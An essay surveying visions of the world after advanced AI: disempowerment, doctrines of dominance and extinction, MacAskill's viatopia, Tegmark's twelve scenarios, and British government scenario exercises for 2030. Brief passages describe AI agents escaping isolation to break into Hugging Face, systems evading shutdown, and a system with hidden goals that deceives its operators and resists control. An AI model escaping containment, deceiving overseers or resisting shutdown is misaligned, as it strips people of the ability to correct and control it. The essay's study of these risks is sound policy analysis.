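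External shocks seem more manageable. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At a constant rate, that adds up to a 63 percent chance over a million years, so an institution would have to be much hardier than humanity to last that long. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be, because machines do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if volcanic dust blocked out the sun. They worry more about alien civilisations and about hacking, since a centralised world might have one flaw that an attacker could exploit everywhere.

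The claim that a regime could use these methods to survive for two centuries is much easier to defend than the claim that it could last a trillion years. A regime that lasted two centuries would be an end state for everybody now alive, so policymakers can leave the longer question open.

### Losing influence without anyone choosing it

Unlike the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which somebody has to build, the lasting outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) could come about without anyone wanting it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers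 and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers alive to spread.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, each of these ties weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegian workers and taxpayers.

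In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but lose their say over what happens. In the absolute version, people may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can outbid them.

This outcome would last because anyone who abandoned it alone would be worse off, like a driver who switched to the other side of the road. A company that went back to human managers would lose business to its competitors, and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Sweden could change the side it drove on because its government could move everybody at once. Reversing this outcome would also require people to act together, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections, protests and public debate would lose their force just as people lost their economic power.

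In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers organise, voters change their minds and governments pass laws, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", possibly before the technology arrives.

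Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, but think competition would push them aside. Jedlička is right that they don't give organised opposition enough weight, though he doesn't show that it would succeed. Strikes have worked because employers needed workers, and mutinies because rulers needed soldiers, and AI could remove both needs. A revolt against automation therefore has a far better chance while the economy still depends on human labour than it would long after machines had replaced it.

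### Three doctrines and their assumptions

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, each with its own expected outcome. Two of the researchers work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and two at the AI company Conjecture. The table shows their scheme.

| Doctrine | Progress in AI | Control | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence soon; the first developer's lead keeps growing | Its operators keep control | One state or group dominates the world |
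| Extinction | Superintelligence soon | People lose control | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Replacement | Usually slower, without overwhelming new powers | People and existing institutions keep control | States and markets continue, with AI doing much or all of the work |

People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction mostly agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. A forecaster who expected a world ruler but changed her mind on that question would have to expect a catastrophe instead. People who expect replacement mostly reject the premise, shared by the other two groups, that AI will overturn politics and economics.

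The scheme leaves out some combinations. For example, several states might develop superintelligence at about the same time and all keep control of it, which would produce a multipolar world. The dominance doctrine excludes this outcome on the assumption that any lead will grow. But a lead could shrink if research grew more difficult faster than AI could accelerate it, or if rivals stole the results.

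Gradual disempowerment is also hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues place it under extinction, yet it requires neither superintelligence nor sudden progress. Under replacement, they discuss much the same mechanism as the "intelligence curse", in which governments that can rent artificial workers lose their reason to look after human ones. Somebody could therefore accept nearly all of the replacement doctrine and still expect people to lose power permanently.

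Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hold a mix of views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears under all three headings. He has written that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and has described a future in which diseases are cured and growth is extraordinary but the political order remains recognisable. These views are consistent if he is unsure which assumptions are true, and a policymaker with the same uncertainty could reasonably hold all three.

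### AI as normal technology

There may be no distinct end state. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the tendency of both utopian and dystopian accounts to treat AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They call AI normal as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how people should treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so AI could transform society and still be normal in their sense.

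On this view, asking about the world after AI is like asking in 1900 about the world after electricity. Electricity changed almost everything, but no settled arrangement followed. People kept changing their laws and habits, and other inventions arrived before they had finished. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only the foreseeable future, so it doesn't rule out a lasting arrangement centuries from now, but it implies that officials who plan today for a final arrangement are planning for the wrong thing.

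Their case rests largely on the delays between capability, deployment and social effects. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built on it, and diffusion, in which people adopt the product and adapt to it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan also notes that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. If change comes this slowly, societies can correct many mistakes, and no company or country is likely to gain a lead that others cannot close.

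*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is good because gradual disempowerment would also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to claim that people will stay in charge of AI as it spreads. They think keeping people in charge requires no technical breakthrough, a view the reply calls "deeply wrong".

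In May 2026, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* still treated whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question, and the evidence from 2026 does not settle it. The progress on research tasks that Chan and colleagues report makes superintelligence harder to dismiss. But it is mostly evidence about invention, which Narayanan and Kapoor never expected to be the slow part. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they criticised readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, arguing that one product is weak evidence about the long run. By the same reasoning, one impressive model in 2026 should not move anyone far in the other direction.

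OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face, which counts against the idea that people can easily control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security failed, as it often does with new technology, and that engineers can improve it.

Neither piece of evidence shows how much authority people are handing over in ordinary life. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. If those figures rose steeply within a few years, the comparison with electricity would be hard to defend. If the figures barely changed while AI kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look much stronger.

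## Choosing an aim without knowing the ideal society

Suppose a government had an accurate description of every society that might follow superintelligence, and knew which policies led to each. Its officials would still have to choose one, and they could not work out which was best from this knowledge alone.

People already want different things from AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, puts survival first. The investor Marc Andreessen wants growth and abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of today's systems, wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be free to refuse harmful systems. One text can't represent a whole movement, but the disagreement clearly goes beyond facts. Andreessen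 and researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute could agree that an automated economy had grown tenfold and still disagree about whether anything had improved.

Values also change over time. The society in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has a six-hour working day, but it also has slaves, and it enslaves citizens who twice travel without permission. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, argues that alleged utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look quite dystopian, and that a utopia designed today would look abhorrent to our descendants. He assumes that our descendants will be more enlightened than we are. If values change without improving, our dislike of Plato's republic does not show that Plato was wrong. But that would also be a reason not to fix an ideal permanently, since later generations would have to live in a society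 they had never wanted.

MacAskill has also argued that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target (Brobin 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*). Suppose, for illustration, that ten separate moral questions matter, such as how to treat digital minds, and each wrong answer halves the value of the future. A society with a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly has less than a 3 percent chance of getting all ten right, and can expect only about 20 percent of the best possible value. A critic might reply that if value is this fragile, planners have little hope of securing it anyway, and would do better to concentrate on futures in which a few broad conditions, such as avoiding dictatorship, are enough.

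### Describing the ideal directly

Some writers describe possible societies anyway and ask readers to compare them. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve in *Life 3.0* (2017). The table groups them by the role of superintelligence, following the summaries in Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017).

| Role of superintelligence | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lives alongside people | **Libertarian utopia:** property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences |
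| Rules or supervises people | **Benevolent dictator:** an AI openly runs society under strict rules that most people welcome. **Protector god:** a hidden AI makes people happy while they feel in control. **Zookeeper:** an AI keeps some unhappy humans around. **Gatekeeper:** an AI interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence |
| Works for people | **Enslaved god:** humans confine an AI and use its inventions for good or ill |
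| Replaces people | **Conquerors:** AIs get rid of humanity. **Descendants:** AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
| Absent | **Egalitarian utopia:** people abolish property and guarantee everyone an income. **1984:** a human surveillance state bans the research. **Reversion:** society gives up modern technology. **Self-destruction:** humanity dies out first by other means |

The scenarios are most useful when compared in pairs. Humans disappear in both the conquerors and the descendants scenarios, so anyone who prefers the descendants must think it matters a great deal how people feel about being replaced. Someone who prefers the protector god to the benevolent dictator may value feeling in control even without being in control. But one-sentence descriptions leave out most of what a voter would want to know, such as how anyone could remove a benevolent dictator that stopped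 being benevolent.

In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), Tegmark also asked the public which of the twelve societies they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all and who should control it. The first 14,866 respondents had chosen to take a survey that accompanied his book, so they were probably far more interested in AI than most people. A large sample does not correct for that bias. Before the American presidential election of 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies and predicted a comfortable win for Alf Landon, who went on to win only two states. Even with a perfectly representative sample, it would be hard to choose among twelve societies by survey, because one could come first with 9 percent of the vote while everyone else detested it.

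Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines one happy outcome in much more depth. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. Machines can then do everything better than people, so human effort no longer has any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Besides losing their jobs, people would no longer need to exercise if tiny machines could train their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better.

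The book is a useful warning to anyone who thinks health and wealth are enough to define a good life, but it helps governments less because Bostrom assumes people have already solved the political problems. The writer Calum Chace finds even the premise of a solved world implausible, since every challenge people solved in the past revealed several new ones.

### Solving one problem at a time

Chace prefers what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopia, a society that keeps getting a little better without ever becoming perfect. Karl Popper defended a similar approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means fighting the most urgent evils rather than pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He thought people could agree that a famine or an epidemic was bad far more easily than they could agree on an ideal society. He also thought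 a complete redesign would take so long that the planners' successors might abandon the original aim. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a related case for pragmatic regulation of AI. They think grand visions persuade people that the future is already determined, which narrows the policies people consider.

MacAskill sees a good deal of merit in this approach but thinks it cannot guide people through a transition to superintelligence, when they will face many huge problems at once. For example, a faster transition might cure diseases sooner, while a slower one would leave more time to improve security and cooperation. Disease and insecurity are both urgent, so aiming to fix urgent problems does not settle which pace is better. MacAskill compares the approach to hill-climbing, a search method that resembles walking in fog and always stepping uphill, which leads to the top of a hill, but perhaps a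 low one.

A commenter named Simon asked MacAskill for cases in which his approach and the piecemeal one would recommend different actions. For example, a company might offer to run a country's hospitals with AI, saving many lives, on condition that the state closes its medical schools. A reformer who counted only this year's deaths would accept, but someone who cared about the country's later choices might refuse, because in twenty years it would have no doctors to go back to. Popper would probably have refused too, since he wanted reforms that people could correct. His piecemeal approach is therefore closer to MacAskill's than the label suggests. Its weakness is that reformers need time to see the results of each step before taking the next, and an intelligence explosion might be too fast for that.

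### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill earlier proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then enter a "long reflection", a stable period in which people would debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. Nobody needs to know the answer today, but the proposal does require people to recognise a better answer when they hear one and to leave one another alone while they look for it.

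In a reply to MacAskill's essay, the AI theorist Wei Dai doubts that they would recognise it. He points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and claims that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He also thinks that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and that few will admit it. He believes the problem needs a breakthrough in "metaphilosophy", an account of how to do philosophy correctly that everyone would find convincing. That standard may be too strict, since many countries abolished slavery without agreeing on a theory of moral argument. But those countries did not rely on discussion alone, and some fought wars over slavery.

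*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, raises a problem that would remain even for one sincere person. Any process of reflection is only a proxy for that person's true values, and proxies tend to fail when people pursue them too hard. A school judged by exam results, for instance, may end up teaching little except how to pass exams. If a civilisation rebuilt itself around whatever theory its reflection produced, a small error in the process could lead to an enormous error in the result. A reader of Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay, suggested that society should therefore never treat any answer as final. This would reduce the damage from a mistaken theory, but some choices, such as letting humanity die out in favour of AI descendants, cannot be undone.

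The same reader asked whether a safe superintelligence would be better than humans at answering such questions. It might be, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. People may have to make some decisions before any trustworthy system exists, including which values to give it.

MacAskill no longer thinks the reflection has to be long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly. Stefan Torges, also at Forethought, replies that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If people change their values partly by raising children, growing old or living with neighbours they once disliked, a faster debate will not produce the same changes. But during a long reflection, somebody would have to prevent impatient groups from seizing territory or settling distant planets.

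### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer proposal is viatopia, a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The name means "by way of this place". He compares it to a good education, which helps teenagers even if they don't yet know what they want to do with their lives. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

The idea borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies also have primary goods. His provisional list includes:

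- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people realise what they value, and its institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

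These goods are not equally useful for every aim. Thomas Nagel made this objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods serve individualistic plans of life better than communal ones. The objection also applies to MacAskill's list, since advanced technology would be of little use to people who wanted Tegmark's reversion and might make their way of life harder to protect. An intermediate aim therefore favours some values over others, though less strongly than a complete utopia would.

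MacAskill also defines a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today.

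Under this definition, a society can be a viatopia despite a high risk of extinction. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of extinction has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies, while a society certain of a future worth 45 does not. Few readers would describe the first society as on track, and it clearly lacks the low catastrophic risk on MacAskill's list. For people who reject putting numbers on value, he offers a second version, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The first society would fail this version, which seems closer to what he means.

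David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer is that viatopia requires less agreement than utopia. Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute could both oppose human extinction and a permanent dictatorship without sharing any picture of the ideal society. But they would disagree about which institutions help "better arguments" to win, or how much inequality a given level of abundance justifies. Viatopia is therefore more useful for identifying what a society should avoid than for deciding what it should build.

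Tristan Katz objected to offering any positive vision. Katz argued that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill thinks, the priority is to delay it, and that an attractive picture of the result might mislead people. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay may not be possible and that people respond better to a goal than to a prohibition alone. A government could accept both points, since a society that wanted to keep its options open might well begin by slowing down.

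### When the conditions conflict

The list is unranked, and its items can conflict. Suppose cheap equipment lets any biology graduate build a pandemic virus at home, and a government proposes an agency that would use AI to watch every laboratory and everyone with the relevant skills. The agency would reduce catastrophic risk, but it would also discourage people from exploring unpopular ideas, and anyone who took control of it might be able to rule indefinitely.

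Suppose, using invented numbers on the same scale as before, that without the agency there is a 20 percent chance of extinction and an 80 percent chance of a future worth 70, for an expected value of 56. The agency would cut the chance of extinction to 2 percent but might become a permanent tyranny worth 10. Creating it is then the better choice only if the chance of tyranny is below 21 percent. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is much worse than extinction, and values it at minus 50, should reject the agency once that chance passes 10.5 percent. Nobody could estimate the chance of tyranny so precisely, and two officials who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to do because they valued the outcomes differently. Both options can also score above 50, so knowing that each is a viatopia would not help the officials choose.

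Careful design could make the conflict less severe. The agency might check orders for synthetic DNA and leave people alone, or it might lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed it. Each limit gives up some protection, because a terrorist might make the DNA at home, or the legislature might let the agency lapse a year before it was needed.

Stability and openness also conflict. In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that a process can have values built into it. The delegates of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred amendments to that clause until then. Americans later used the amendment procedure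 to abolish slavery, but only after a civil war.

### Who holds power in the meantime

Mathers also noticed that MacAskill's essay does not mention the concentration of power or wealth. Somebody has to keep the peace, decide when a debate has gone on long enough and control the most capable AI systems while it continues. If many groups could each cause a catastrophe, one powerful authority might seem safest during the dangerous period. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view is "not insane", but that he favours distributing power widely. He thinks that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, that people who gain total power tend to be unusually bad, and that rulers without equals hear too little criticism to improve.

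Yet MacAskill has also worked on the design of an international project, led mainly by democracies, to build superintelligence. Critics called the idea dystopian because the project might have to shut down its competitors to stay ahead. MacAskill admits there is a "huge tension", but argues that the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone, and that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition. He argues that five countries are unlikely to all do so, and that each would have a reason to insist that their shared AI refuse to help anyone stage a coup.

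The strength of this defence depends on how the members share control. If each of five countries had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03 percent, but the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 percent. A coalition is therefore much safer than a single country if no member can use the system without the others, but possibly more dangerous if any member can seize it. In practice the chances would be correlated, because the same technology and economic shocks would affect all five countries.

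### Markets and diversity

Simon suggested that markets might be the best path to a good future. Governments would tax activities that harm other people and prevent any one company from controlling superintelligence, and the future would then emerge from what people buy and sell. Nobody would have to choose an ideal society, which makes this a kind of viatopia. He appealed to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he said show that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

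Ord replied that the theorems don't show this. The first theorem is that such markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A world in which one person has nearly everything and eight billion are miserable can be Pareto efficient. The second theorem is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if a government first redistributes wealth, and reaching the best one may depend mostly on that redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution matters, and proposed starting from existing taxes and benefits before designing anything new. That is sensible as long as governments put those taxes in place before most people lose the bargaining power their work gives them.

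The futurist Eric Drexler is more hopeful about agreement. In what he calls Paretopia, AI makes so much wealth possible that almost everyone gains more from cooperating than from fighting over shares. If the economy grew to a hundred times its current size, someone whose share fell from a tenth to a twentieth would still be fifty times as rich. This argument applies to goods like medicines and houses, but not to military supremacy, which two rivals cannot both have.

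Others would let many kinds of society exist side by side. Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" of communities that pursue different ideals, which people may leave freely and which cannot impose their ideals on one another. MacAskill has proposed something similar, in the hope that the best societies would win out as people moved to them. Simon suggested designing the competition so that the societies that spread are the ones whose members live well, since otherwise the winners might be those that grow fastest or fight best. A world of free communities would need some authority to make sure people could leave, and to rescue children from a community that never told them they could. That authority would have to be stronger than any of the communities, so the problem of who holds power would remain.

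### What company leaders describe

Leaders of AI companies have published visions of their own. MacAskill says that they have typically pointed to particular benefits, such as cures for disease, better mental health and prosperity, and that these fall far short of a complete vision. He is mostly right, but two of the leaders have also discussed institutions.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Much of the essay is about such benefits, but he also outlines an international strategy he calls an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. He hopes the coalition's rivals would eventually find it better to cooperate. He also suggests that AI could make courts more impartial. He is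 much vaguer about the economy. He thinks the present system may eventually stop making sense, and that a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of the solution. He says which countries should lead, but little about who within them would control the AI or how citizens could remove those people from office.

Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) predicts abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while society grows rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. His plan is to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides. He offers principles for sharing power but does not propose a body to set the bounds or prevent concentration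 of power.

Altman had been more specific four years earlier. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their value each year, payable in shares, and private land at the same rate. The fund would make an annual payment to every adult citizen. This proposal is detailed enough to criticize, unlike a promise of abundance. For example, it would pay nothing to a Kenyan whose job American AI had replaced. It would also need a government strong enough to collect the tax every year from companies that might by then own superintelligence.

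## How sets of scenarios are built

Amodei and Altman each describe one future. An official who has to write an employment or defence policy this year may not want to bet on either and could instead prepare for several, an approach called scenario planning. Herman Kahn made it famous at RAND in the 1950s, when he studied how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no record from which to calculate odds. Instead, he wrote out possible sequences of events and looked for the points where a decision could change the outcome.

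The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In 1972 its planners, led by Pierre Wack, showed managers a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Prices roughly quadrupled after the embargo of October 1973, and Shell's managers had at least thought about how they would respond. One success is weak evidence for a method, but it helped persuade many companies and governments to copy Shell.

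### Combining uncertainties

Scenario builders usually start by listing the critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but whose values nobody knows. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, calls them strategic parameters, a term it takes from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. The builders give each factor a few possible values, often just its two extremes. Each combination of values, one per factor, is a candidate scenario.

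A set of scenarios is easy to build from one factor. The economist Anton Korinek considered three possibilities for when AGI arrives: business as usual, about twenty years and about five years. Anthropic has distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis combines the two lists into a grid of nine scenarios, which can help planners notice interactions they would miss by considering each factor separately. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years because that leaves more time for safety research, but want it in five if safety turned out to be easy, since the benefits would come sooner.

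The grid soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law could cope with advanced AI, chose factors that yield 486 combinations. They assessed the factors mostly one at a time, so they could not see how the factors interacted. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts to forecast each factor and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that such clusters are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. This is a problem because people often turn to scenarios when they don't trust the forecasts.

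A less automated way to narrow down the combinations is morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The builders compare factors two at a time and look for values that could not occur together. Six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values to check, and each impossible pair eliminates 625 combinations. Checking pairs can still miss a conflict among three factors, just as any two of three friends can ride in a two-seat car but all three cannot.

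From whatever survives, the builders choose a few contrasting combinations and write a story for each that explains how the world got there.

### The British exercise of 2023

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) shows the whole procedure. The office, which advises British ministers, did the work quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. It consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and government.

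The Government Office for Science used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertainties, which it grouped into five axes: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context. It described two extremes for each axis. On the safety axis, for example, safeguards keep pace with AI at one extreme and fall behind at the other. Two extremes on five axes give 32 combinations. The team tested each extreme against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The Office admits that the extremes were unrealistically simple. It used them to narrow down the combinations, then scored the chosen scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis and wrote them up in detail.

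Grouping 27 uncertainties into five made the exercise possible, but it also combined factors that can vary independently. For example, the "higher use" extreme included both businesses that sell attractive AI products and a public that feels positive about AI. It is easy to imagine a world in which people use AI constantly and resent it, but that world fits neither extreme.

The final five were:

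- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** developers release highly capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology firms control capable but narrow systems that start to replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for crime multiply.
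- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** very general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to test fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than many people expected, and investors lose interest.

None of these scenarios describes a mostly happy world. The team left such worlds out on purpose, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action and the scenarios included no new action by the UK government.

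### The five scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updated the set. It scores six uncertainties on five-point scales, which allows the 15,625 combinations mentioned above. It still presents five scenarios, or one combination in 3,125, although many of the others would produce nearly the same story. The table uses the scores from the scenario narratives, some of which differ from those in the charts and annex.

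| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good, since a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores cover only the range the office finds plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

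In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and specialised data. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little freedom because they worry about liability and reliability. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff in a few sectors. A market correction sets AI companies back, and China gains on the United States as competition shifts towards price and manufacturing.

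AI is no more capable in **Open Frontier**, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to matching the best private ones. Businesses everywhere get cheap AI, and so do criminals, who can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down.

In both **Augmented Growth** and **Transformation Economy**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In the second, two American companies dominate the market and employers suddenly replace workers from 2029, only half of whom find new jobs. The unemployed spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI should have brought, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

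In **Take-Off**, AI automates AI research and by 2029 outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls the best systems, with China close behind. One system has developed hidden goals during training and resists human control. Its operators, afraid of losing the race, dismiss the warning signs and put it in charge of critical systems.

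The Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption after peer reviewers commented on the 2023 axes. This lets it contrast two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, that both have high adoption but very different outcomes for workers. The office also moved constraints such as computing power into the capability axis and renamed safety "security".

Most of the scenarios have a predecessor. Slow Burn replaces AI Disappoints, because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Open Frontier descends from the Wild West but has lower capability and more of the benefits of open models. Transformation Economy descends from AI Disrupts the Workforce, with adoption raised from 3 to 5, because AI cannot replace workers across the economy unless many firms use it. The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with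 opportunities.

To make room, the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge into Take-Off. The Knife's Edge scenario scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, so the old set included very advanced AI that mostly worked as intended. In the new set, the only scenario with AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything is also the one in which the leading system deceives its operators. Ministers therefore have no scenario for considering who should control a superhuman system that obeys orders.

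### Why likelihoods and British policy are missing

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, and argues that neither more data nor calculation can resolve this. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a paper for the same summit, had already called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. Assigning probabilities is also difficult in practice because the scenarios overlap and the world could move from one to another, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent.

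Convergence Analysis observes that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners eventually have to judge which scenarios are more likely. It recommends using scenarios to find the questions most worth forecasting. For example, if a training scheme works in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy, the Treasury might want a forecast of whether employers will use AI to assist workers or to replace them.

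People also form views about how likely scenarios are, even when no one publishes percentages. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and kept only the last three, reasoning that the important question for hospitals was how they would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may be right, but a plan tested only against those three scenarios could fail if the technology falls short.

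The scenarios leave out British policy for a different reason. The Government Office for Science wants departments to test their own policies in each scenario, and a department could not easily use a scenario that already included a national retraining programme to test whether the country needs one. This omission makes every scenario unrealistic in one respect, and in the 2023 exercise the office itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

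It is also hard to leave a government out of a world in which it is an important actor. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems, so the scenario already includes one of Britain's policies. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a factor that another has to accept. For example, a hospital manager can treat international standards as fixed, but the Foreign Office helps to negotiate them.

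### Plausible and probable

The Government Office for Science called a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen, given the bounds of uncertainty. This is a much weaker claim than that it probably will. For instance, the experts thought that open access went best with lower capability, but the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI has the highest score on both open access and capability. They could consider that combination unusual but still possible. The office also listed "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030, such as a security breach that makes the leading company's models public. It did not say how likely an event must be to count as plausible rather than as a wildcard.

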